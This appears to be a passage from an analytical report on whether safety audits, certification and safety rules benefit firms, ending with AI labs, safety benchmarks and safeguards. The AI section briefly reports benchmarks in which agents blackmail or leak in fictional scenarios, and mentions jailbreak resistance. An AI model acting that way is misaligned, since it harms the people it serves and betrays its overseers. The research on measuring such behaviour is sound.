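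To check whether auditors reported honestly under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had stayed in it. Auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking too good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

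Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5 per cent, a reduction of roughly 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where their pay didn't depend on the client. The old system's false reports therefore came largely from its incentives, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones wouldn't have been enough.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. For organic waste that uses up oxygen in rivers, a reduction of that size would be around 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution hardly changed. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings,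 the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely penalised plants slightly over the limit, so they had little to fear from an honest auditor. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

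Because the changes were introduced together, we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think that the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still get more business.

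### When the audited firm pays

Gujarat's old audit system had safeguards that sounded strict. Audit teams had to renew their licence every two years, no plant could use the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. These rules achieved little while plants chose their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings. A code of conduct for auditors is therefore poor evidence that their reports are true.

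Forest and ISO 14001 auditors have the same conflict of interest but may be more honest, because a large audit firm with a valuable name has more to lose from a scandal than a small one selling reports for a few hundred dollars. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can help when there are few auditors, but doubt that it is enough without a regulator watching.

The back-checks may be difficult to copy elsewhere, because a bonus for accuracy requires an agreed measure of accuracy. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a management system is adequate, as may two evaluators about whether an AI model is safe to release.

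Companies can also leave a voluntary programme. Plants in Gujarat couldn't legally avoid the audit, but Nash reports that some companies apparently resigned from the chemical industry's association when it pressed them to improve. Honest auditors could therefore shrink a voluntary programme without making any plant cleaner, unless customers or regulators penalise the companies that quit.

India has since adopted part of the reform nationally. Rules from its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors, but leave fee payment to later guidelines. The duties they list for auditors also include audits assigned by a project's owner, which seems to conflict with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditors won't be independent without pooled payment and strong penalties for false reports.

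### Which features seem to matter

The best evidence favours combining honest outside checks with a penalty the firm fears. In Gujarat, honest reports reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it. At Peach Bottom, INPO knew about the problems for years but made little progress until the regulator acted. Griffiths and colleagues also cite a study of the Strategic Goals Program, a voluntary scheme for metal finishers, in which the threat of regulation helped explain emission cuts by both participants and non-participants.

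Public data without penalties may help a little, as 33/50 perhaps did, but self-reporting looks worse. In another study that Griffiths and colleagues cite, companies that joined a federal greenhouse gas registry and reported their own reductions increased their emissions, while non-participants' emissions fell.

These programmes differ in many other ways, including industry, decade and the harms they addressed. Only the Gujarat researchers controlled which rules applied to whom, and they were studying compulsory audits. So the case for combining checks with penalties is reasonably good, but there is too little evidence to rank the other features.

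| Programme | Sanctions | Outside checks | Measured outcomes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Peer pressure; no expulsions | Optional review by industry managers and outsiders, added in the mid-1990s | Toxic emissions, serious accidents | No faster cuts in emissions; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Members had to obtain certification | Audits of management systems, not emission levels | Toxic emissions, serious accidents | No detectable effect, with wide margins of error |
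| FSC | Loss of the certificate | Yearly audits, which the company normally pays for | Tree cover, logging damage, mammals | Mixed on deforestation; more large mammals in central Africa |
| 33/50 | None | None, but the law required plants to report releases | Releases of 17 chemicals | Disputed; depends on the control group |
| INPO | Peer pressure; the regulator can close a plant | Inspections by INPO and staff of other companies | Unplanned shutdowns | Large fall, but no control group |
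| ISO 14001 | Loss of the certificate | Audits by a firm the company chooses and pays | Emissions, legal compliance | Improvements, possibly due to self-selection |
| Gujarat's old audits (compulsory) | Fines, closure, loss of electricity | Auditor chosen and paid by the plant | Accuracy of reports | 29% of readings falsely reported as legal |
| Gujarat's new audits (compulsory) | Fines, closure, loss of electricity | Random assignment, central payment, back-checks | Accuracy of reports, actual pollution | About 80% fewer false reports; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |

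## Share prices, import prices and market shares as evidence of who gained

Responsible Care didn't make its members cut emissions faster, but it may still have made them money. To find out who gained from a programme or a safety law, economists look at share prices, the prices and quantities of goods sold, and the market shares of large and small firms.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. The researcher measures how the share normally moves with the stock market, then uses this to predict its return in the days after the news. The gap between the actual and predicted return is called the abnormal return.

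Suppose a chemical company's shares usually move 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market. In the week after a competitor's plant explodes, the market falls by 1 per cent, so the shares should fall by 1.2 per cent. If they fall by 2.2 per cent instead, the abnormal return is minus 1 per cent. A company worth $5 billion has then lost about $50 million because of its competitor's explosion.

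Share prices are a reasonable guide to expected profits, including the effects of laws that may be years away, because investors lose money when they misjudge a company. But a share price doesn't show why investors changed their minds, and it doesn't measure the effects on people who live near a company's plants.

### Other companies' accidents

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for fires, leaks and explosions and ended up with 92 accidents, excluding those that injured nobody, those that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal, which was too extreme. For each accident, they added up every other company's abnormal returns over five days.

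Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the chemical industry by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, roughly what the companies responsible for accidents lost on average over the whole period. After Responsible Care began, the loss to other firms was negligible.

Barnett and King cite studies of other industries suggesting that a firm often loses overall when a competitor has an accident, even though customers could switch to it. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

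The protection depended on which company had the accident. Before Responsible Care, accidents at companies in the trade association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents at companies outside it. Under the programme, that difference disappeared. But members' own shares were no better protected than those of non-members, so a company could refuse to join and still get the same benefit. In this respect, the programme helped the industry but gave members no advantage over outsiders. If a shared AI safety standard worked in the same way, it would also protect labs that ignored it.

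An earlier study, *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett, 2007), suggests that only members benefited. Chemical companies' share prices became more volatile after Bhopal, and this later subsided for members of Responsible Care but not for non-members. The two results are compatible, since the first concerns losses in the days after an accident and the second concerns price swings in general. However, members were larger and more focused on chemicals, so something else in the 1990s may have made their share prices less volatile.

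The estimates in the 2008 study are less certain than they look. It has 30,751 observations, one for each company after each accident, but companies' shares react to the same news in the same week. The published margins of error appear to treat the observations as independent, which makes them too narrow. Only about 4 per cent of the observations, covering perhaps four or five accidents, come from before Bhopal, so the estimated rise from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent is based on very few events. The later fall is better supported, because most of the accidents happened after 1989 and at least a dozen probably happened between Bhopal and the programme.

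### Lower risk or better public relations?

Investors may have believed that Responsible Care's members had become safer, and so may have seen an accident at one member as bad luck rather than a sign that its competitors were careless too. The evidence that the programme prevented some accidents in its first decade fits this explanation, but its emissions record doesn't.

Barnett and King favour better communication as the explanation. The programme's first code required companies to tell neighbours about the risks of their plants. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising and upgraded its emergency response centre. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said they feared it less and valued the company's openness. People who already know that a plant is risky learn less from an accident there. But the researchers didn't measure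 how much any company communicated, so they inferred this explanation from the pattern of share prices and anecdotes.

Lobbying could have produced the same pattern. If the association got better at stopping new laws, an accident would cost other companies less, even with the public as worried as before. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, just after the programme began, and investors may have thought that the worst of the new regulation was over. That belief would explain a general fall in losses, but not why the fall was concentrated in accidents at members' plants. Fading memories of Bhopal don't seem to explain it either, since the time since the disaster had no significant effect.

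Researchers could separate the effects of safety and publicity by sorting members according to their accident records. If investors were responding to lower risk, accidents at members with improving records should have done little harm to other firms' share prices, while accidents at members with poor records should still have done a lot. If investors were responding to publicity, the harm should have shrunk most where companies gave the most tours and bought the most advertising, whatever their records. Insurance premiums would also be useful evidence, because insurers lose money if they mistake good publicity for safety.

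Until someone runs such a test, the share prices are good evidence that the industry profited and poor evidence that it became safer.

### A ban on illegally logged wood

American timber companies could gain more directly from a rule. In May 2008, Congress extended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, to foreign timber. The amendment made it illegal to import wood cut, transported or sold in breach of the source country's forestry laws. It also required importers to declare the species of tree and the country where it grew.

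Both environmental groups and American industry groups that stood to gain supported the law. At a hearing in October 2007 on a version of the bill, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, testified in favour alongside the American Forest & Paper Association and the Hardwood Federation, according to the House Committee on Natural Resources' *Legal Timber Protection Act* (2008). An association of wood importers opposed it. BuildingGreen lists Greenpeace and the Sierra Club among the other supporters. Senator Ron Wyden, who introduced the amendment, was open about the commercial motive. Woodworking Network's *The Lacey Act, Plywood Antidumping and the Sen. Wyden Connection* quotes him as saying it would "help level the playing field for American manufacturers".

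The Congressional Research Service's *The Lacey Act* (2014) cites a projection that American wood exports would be worth about $460 million more a year without illegal logging. Higher domestic prices would bring the total gain to about $1 billion. Both figures come from a 2004 report by the American Forest & Paper Association, which had an obvious interest in a high estimate. They also depend on illegally logged wood disappearing from the entire world market, so a ban in one importing country could deliver only part of that gain.

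### What happened to imports

*The impacts of the Lacey Act Amendment of 2008* (Prestemon, 2014) estimated the law's effect from monthly import records. Prices of tropical lumber from Bolivia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Peru rose by double-digit percentages, and quantities fell by about twice as much. Hardwood plywood from Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia showed the same pattern, but plywood from China changed less. Mongabay's *High pressure* (2015) puts the price increases at 30 to 60 per cent and the largest falls in quantity at 70 per cent.

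Prices of imported wood rose while quantities fell, as should happen when a law makes wood harder to supply. American housebuilding collapsed at about the same time, which also reduced imports, but a fall in demand should have lowered prices too. Prestemon also used Canadian wood as a comparison, since the law hardly affected it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because builders and furniture makers may not use Canadian hardwood for the same things as tropical hardwood, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Lacey Act's Effectiveness in Reducing Illegal Wood Imports* (2015) notes. Bridegam, Eastin and Bare's *The Effects of the 2008 Lacey Act Amendment on International Trade* used control groups built from other countries' trade and found few significant changes in American imports from suspicious sources. It did find a substantial fall in imports of primary products, such as raw wood,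 whose origin is easier to trace than that of a finished chair. *The long-term effects of the Lacey Act Amendment on high-risk timber species* (2025), which followed two types of hardwood from Indonesia and Malaysia until 2023, found significant effects that changed over time.

The law probably raised the cost of importing some tropical wood into the United States. It is less clear how much American producers gained.

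### Did American producers gain?

The best sign that American producers gained comes from hardwood plywood. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, imports supplied 69 per cent of American consumption in 2007 and 62 per cent in 2011, and the decline began at about the time of the law. American producers' share therefore rose from 31 to 38 per cent, though the housing slump had hit the market. Imports' share also fell in lumber and paper, but those declines had started one to four years before the law.

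Zhang, Lin and Prestemon, in *The Lacey Act Amendment of 2008 and the U.S. Trade Balance*, found that total forest product imports fell after the law but that its effect on the trade balance wasn't statistically significant. Their equation for exports doesn't include the law, so it can't test the projected $460 million gain. A gain of that size would be hard to detect anyway, because it was about 2 per cent of the $21.3 billion of forest products America exported in 2008, and exchange rates could easily change exports by more than that in a year. The paper's simulations do suggest that owners of legal timber benefit from such laws.

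None of these studies examines how American timber companies' share prices changed as the bill moved through Congress. An event study might show whether investors expected the companies to gain, although the financial crisis would complicate the analysis.

### Why the ban may also have helped forests

The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that American imports of illegal wood fell by 32 to 44 per cent after the law, and says the law contributed. About two-thirds of the reduction came from Chinese products, mostly because China had started buying more of its timber from countries with little illegal logging. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how much wood from each country is illegal. Imports from high-risk countries were slightly higher in 2013 than in 2007, and their share of all American wood imports rose from 19 to 27 per cent.

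Fewer illegal imports don't necessarily mean less illegal logging, because loggers can sell elsewhere. Bridegam and colleagues saw signs that suspicious wood was moving to buyers in China, India and the Middle East. But a logger who loses American customers will probably have to accept a lower price from the others, which makes illegal logging less attractive. The European Union and Australia later passed similar laws, leaving loggers fewer places to sell. An environmental gain is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it in the forests.

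The law fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, since American producers supported a rule that made competing wood more expensive. But some of that wood had been cheap because its producers stole trees or avoided taxes, and an environmentalist with no financial interest in timber would also have wanted them to pay. If the law did reduce illegal logging, it belongs with the measures that both reduce risk and hurt rivals.

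The law also imposed costs on honest importers. The Congressional Research Service reports that they file about 40,000 declarations a month at a total cost of $56 million a year, or roughly $117 each. That is trivial for a shipload of plywood but not for a small batch of rare wood for guitars. The service expects that larger companies and those that buy in bulk from one source can more easily afford to check their suppliers, but it notes that no one had comprehensively analysed the law's costs and benefits for different industries.

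### Certification costs for small forest owners

Forest certification shows how strongly size can affect the cost of meeting a standard. *Profitability and Sustainability in Responsible Forestry* (Breukink, Levin and Mo, 2015), a study for WWF, cites surveys from North and South America. Median costs ranged from $6.45 to $39.31 per hectare for forests under 4,000 hectares, and from $0.07 to $0.49 for those of 400,000 hectares or more. The lowest median for small forests is about 13 times the highest for large ones. CIFOR's *Timber certification in Mexico and Central America* also found lower costs per hectare in larger operations.

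In the WWF study of 11 certified operations, those with a turnover below $5 million gained financially from certification while larger ones made small losses, even though one would expect small owners to be at a disadvantage. Small producers and tropical ones may get bigger price premiums, or improve more when they adopt modern management.

I would be cautious about this result because it comes from only eleven operations, all of which had already chosen certification and belonged to a WWF network. The sample excludes owners who looked at the price and decided against certification. WWF also helped to establish FSC and regards it as the most credible forest label.

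Tian, Rubino and colleagues (2022), in *Private landowners' willingness-to-pay for certifying forestland and influencing factors*, asked 562 small forest owners in Arkansas, including some who hadn't joined a certification programme, how much they would pay to certify their land. They offered an average of $12.10 per property, compared with a cost of about $75. Those willing to pay anything offered $57.60 on average, which implies that about four-fifths would pay nothing. Only about 5 per cent of such forest in the state was certified.

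The average property in the survey was 30 hectares, so its owner could probably afford $75. Most owners probably stay out because they expect to gain little, and perhaps because they dislike the paperwork. They can still sell uncertified wood. High costs for small producers would protect large ones from competition only if major buyers refused uncertified wood or a law required certification.

### Cement plants and website suppliers

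Small firms and newcomers can't ignore a compulsory standard. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, examined how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected American cement makers. He modelled companies' decisions to enter the market, expand or close, and used the decisions they had made to estimate their costs. The amendments significantly increased the cost of opening a new plant.

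Fewer new plants meant less competition for existing ones. Ryan estimated that the amendments caused a combined loss to cement buyers and producers of between $810 million and $3.2 billion. The full model showed a gain for existing companies, while a simpler calculation that ignored entry would have shown a loss. The estimates leave out the value of cleaner air, so they don't show that the amendments were a mistake. They also depend on the model, because nobody can observe the plants that companies would otherwise have built.

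Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the European Union began enforcing its data protection law in 2018, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose 17 per cent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook increased their relative share.

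The law was arguably meant to reduce the number of companies receiving personal data, so this reduction may have both improved privacy and strengthened the largest firms. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The largest firms' advantage would therefore be exaggerated in data from the first week alone and missed in the overall total a year later.

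These two studies are among the better evidence that safety or privacy rules can favour established firms, but neither shows that the firms that gained had asked for the rules.

### Does DuPont fit the pattern?

DuPont's early promise to give up ozone-damaging refrigerants helped bring about the stricter treaty, and the company seems to have gained from the treaty. The ozone layer is now recovering, so the treaty is another plausible case of a rule that reduced harm and helped one company more than its rivals.

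However, DuPont's advantage had a different source from those in forestry and cement, where large companies could spread a fixed cost over more sales. DuPont and its competitors were all about to lose the same product, but its competitors had less to replace it with. Because DuPont was losing those sales too, it could profit only if its research on substitutes paid off. An AI lab would be in a similar position if it supported a ban on an unsafe training method after developing a better one.

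The timing also makes it less likely that DuPont had long planned the move as an attack on competitors. In early March 1988, its chairman told US senators that the scientific evidence didn't yet justify dramatic cuts. The company probably changed course later that month because of new evidence of ozone damage, and it could afford to because of its lead in substitutes.

Lyon's judgement that DuPont gained more than anyone else is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement. Measuring the gain would require DuPont's profits from substitutes, minus the profits it gave up, and the same figures for its competitors. Share prices would help little because refrigerants were a small part of DuPont's business.

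### How often has anyone measured an advantage?

Researchers have measured profits, prices or market shares in most of the cases below, but have rarely measured whether one group of firms gained at another's expense.

| Case | Evidence on who gained | Advantage over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Share prices after accidents | None found after accidents; members' shares became less volatile |
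| FSC | Costs and earnings of certified forests | Unclear; no good comparison group |
| 33/50 | Participants' current returns and expected profits | Expected profits rose; nobody measured losses to rivals |
| Lacey Act | Import prices and quantities, producers' market share | Likely in hardwood plywood |
| Spotted owl rules | Weyerhaeuser's earnings | Likely, but without a control group |
| Coal scrubber rule | Details of the rule and who supported it | Alleged |
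| Ozone treaty | DuPont's lead in substitutes | Alleged, with good reason |
| Clean Air Act and cement | A model of entry and investment | Estimated, over potential newcomers |
| EU data protection law | Suppliers' market shares | Measured, but partly temporary |

Of the nine cases, only cement and data protection have a strong estimate of an advantage over rivals, though the Lacey Act comes fairly close. The nine are well-known cases, not a random sample, so this proportion is weak evidence about safety rules in general. The three cases with the best estimates all involve laws. The evidence that voluntary programmes gave members an advantage over outsiders is much weaker, as one would expect if outsiders could ignore the programme or benefit from it without joining.

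Showing that a company used a safety rule against its competitors requires evidence that it sought the rule and that it gained at their expense. The Lacey Act has the best combination of the two. Producers testified for the bill, and import prices rose afterwards. Even in this case, how much American producers gained is still a guess.

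## Whether AI safety research gives a lab something rivals lack

Existing cement makers and the largest advertising suppliers gained from laws that burdened other firms more than them. An AI lab might gain without any law if its safety research led to a product that customers preferred and rivals couldn't match.

Whether rivals can match a lab's safety research depends on excludability, the economic term for an owner's ability to stop others from using something. Once a lab publishes a safety method, any rival that can afford to use it can do so. Any lasting advantage over rivals therefore has to come from what the lab keeps, such as its data, tools, staff or reputation.

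### What labs publish and what they keep

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI between 2020 and March 2025 and Anthropic with 62, after adjusting for authorship. These totals cover all their work on generative AI, not just safety. Other researchers cite both labs heavily, and companies' share of citations is even larger in research on safety and reliability. Citations show that the labs' ideas spread, but don't prove that a rival adopted their methods.

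It is much harder to find out what labs withhold. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted leading labs' published safety papers and warned that unpublished work could be a significant omission. A lab might keep a result secret because it would help competitors, or simply because nobody wanted to write the paper. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so they don't know how much of a lab's safety research could give it an advantage over rivals.

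What staff know is hard to keep secret, because researchers often move between companies and universities. Tools may be easier to protect. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that check requests for signs of misuse. The company said that queries on some topics would go to a weaker model, that this would happen in under 5 per cent of sessions, and that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

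Some of these safeguards were invisible to users, and Anthropic later apologised for that. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Secrecy therefore had a safety purpose, but it would also have made the safeguard harder for a competitor to copy, so a lab's secrecy about a safeguard is poor evidence about its motive.

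A classifier probably also improves as its developer sees more real attacks, and a lab with millions of users sees more of them than a start-up does. If so, records of attempted misuse could be among the hardest safety assets to copy. Nobody has published an estimate of their value.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the report on the model's tests and safeguards, mentions protections covering "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). If the model refuses to help with such work, this might slow dangerous automated research, but it might also hinder anyone using the model to build a rival.

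### Human feedback, a safety method that became a product

The best-known safety method that improved a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach an AI system goals that are hard to write down.

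OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The paper had been public for five years by then, and several competitors soon offered chatbots trained in a similar way. The method made chatbots much more useful, but it can't explain why one lab stayed ahead.

ChatGPT did stay ahead with consumers. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of them, Google's Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. Zou points out that users' saved conversations, preferences and files make it harder to switch. Being first and having a familiar name probably helped too. OpenAI could also keep its collection of human comparisons private, but that would give it an advantage in data rather than method.

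### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

People tend to prefer answers from a smarter model, so training a model to please them may have as much to do with capability as with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also reflect capability. They define safetywashing as presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

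The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to combine these into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are exactly reversed.

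| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
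| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks are about as closely tied to capability as capability tests are to each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are open to safetywashing. For example, they criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a version of a bias test as a safety measure even though its correlation with capability was 0.77.

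A lab could therefore top many safety rankings just by training a bigger model, but its advantage over smaller labs would come from computing power. The last three rows matter more for whether safety research can protect a lab's market position, because more capable models tended to do worse on those tests. To do well on them, a lab has to work on them specifically.

An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. A patient benefits from an AI model that makes fewer medical errors, whether the developer reduced them through safety research or by buying more chips. The study also can't separate the two causes completely, because the companies with the most computing power may also have done the most safety training.

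### What later comparisons found

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two exams of general and scientific knowledge. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks.

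When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to about 40, the last two figures moved to −0.16 and 0.34. The changes were within the margin of error. More capable models were clearly better at tasks, but the evidence doesn't show they were reliably safer or less safe.

After adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leaking results and over half in the jailbreak results. Some of this could be chance, because most developers contributed only a few models. It is still the best sign in this research that some labs make safer models than other labs do at the same level of capability. It doesn't show whether those labs use secret methods or put more effort into published ones.

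Customers would struggle to identify the safer labs from benchmark scores. Among 18 models scored on the same three tests, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B ranked first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. The harmful-task test counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. On another measure, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have outscored five of 21 models.

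*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and named two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family as the safest. It credited their ability to reason before answering. Anyone can download the weights of all three, so a competitor could start from one of them without doing the original safety work. This makes it hard to describe their safety training as a lasting advantage over rivals.

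Reasoning doesn't guarantee safety, however. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) found that two strong reasoning models did significantly worse on safety tasks than models trained with its own method. The comparison is small and was meant to promote that method. But it fits the larger study's finding that further training can weaken a model's safety if developers don't treat safety as a goal in its own right.

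### What safety costs in performance

Researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for the performance a model loses through safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, and cites more recent evidence that safety training can disturb a model's reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance compared with the same model before safety training. If a model solved 80 of 100 problems before the training and 76 after, the tax would be four points.

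How much safety work reduces a model's performance depends on the method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, advises measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial examples to a model's ordinary training data, which only marginally affects its general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to use techniques that are simple and sacrifice little performance. Competitors can also copy these techniques most easily, so a lab may gain the least advantage from inventing the methods that most reduce risk across the industry.

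Safeguards added after training can also lower a model's performance. In September 2026 Anthropic sold the same model as Fable 5.1, with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of engineering and scientific computing. Both scores have a standard error of about two points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points.

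In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the score gap came from tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". According to paddo, the test contains no hacking tasks, so the lost points came from false alarms. A more precise classifier would recover them without letting through more attacks. Such a classifier is probably the most plausible way for safety work to give a lab a lasting technical advantage, because precision is useful to customers and a classifier is easy to keep private.

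Anthropic has so far kept its lead despite the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3 per cent on the public leaderboard for the same test, though with different supporting software. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June, Fable 5 with its safeguards on scored four points above the next-highest model, also Anthropic's, on an independent index.

Safeguards may also bring in sales. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's protections. If so, a lab with an equally capable model and a worse classifier would have to restrict its model, annoy more customers or accept more misuse. But a lab that doesn't mind the misuse may lose little money by accepting it, unless the law makes the lab pay for the damage.

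Customers don't seem to have asked for these protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the new model addresses customer feedback on safeguards, price and data retention. For safeguards, the improvement it offered was fewer false alarms. A safeguard that protects third parties looks more like a burden on the customer, which a good lab can reduce more than its rivals do.

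### What customers will pay for

Customers do value protections for themselves. Zou asked each person six times to choose one of two imaginary subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou used these choices to estimate how much extra people would pay for each feature. The largest amount was $11.20 a month to keep staff from reading their conversations, and it was higher when the task was sensitive.

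Nobody in this experiment had to spend real money, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do. Zou also works for a company, Profound, though the survey isn't from one of the labs. The bigger limitation is that the experiment covered only data handling, so it doesn't show what anyone would pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. Those who chose a personalised AI service bid more than the label was worth to them in theory, though the average bid across all participants was close to the theoretical optimum. The label removed all doubt about a leak, which no real lab can promise, so an ordinary certificate would probably fetch less.

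Trust in AI generally seems to bring in more paying customers without making each one pay more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), greater trust was associated with 1.52 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 60 per cent. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant association with the size of the fee. The question was about AI in general, so the result doesn't show that a trusted lab takes customers from a less trusted one.

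In Zou's survey, 59 per cent of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness placed Claude higher, as did 66 per cent of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of users. Among Claude's users, 34 per cent had a paid plan, compared with 32 per cent of ChatGPT's and 18 per cent of Gemini's. Trust may therefore help Anthropic earn more from a small group, but Claude's popularity for coding could explain the higher share of paid plans just as well.

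Only 41 per cent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but a single survey can't rule out that they chose it because they already trusted it. Non-users trusted ChatGPT and Gemini more, at 54 and 60 per cent, probably because they knew the names. A reputation is hard to copy, but much of it may have little to do with safety research.

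### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, the US Defense Department used procurement rules, which can reward a safer supplier, to punish Anthropic for limiting how Claude could be used. The department had demanded that the company drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused and lost its contract on 27 February. The department also moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from working with other defence contractors.

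Consumers, by contrast, moved towards Claude. It overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up each day (Fortune, 2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires* says that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent the day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, while downloads fell 13 per cent.

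Those percentages may describe small changes. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app on a given day, a rise of 295 per cent means about four in a thousand. Some of Claude's growth had also begun earlier. Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) reports that daily sign-ups had tripled since November, three months before the contract ended.

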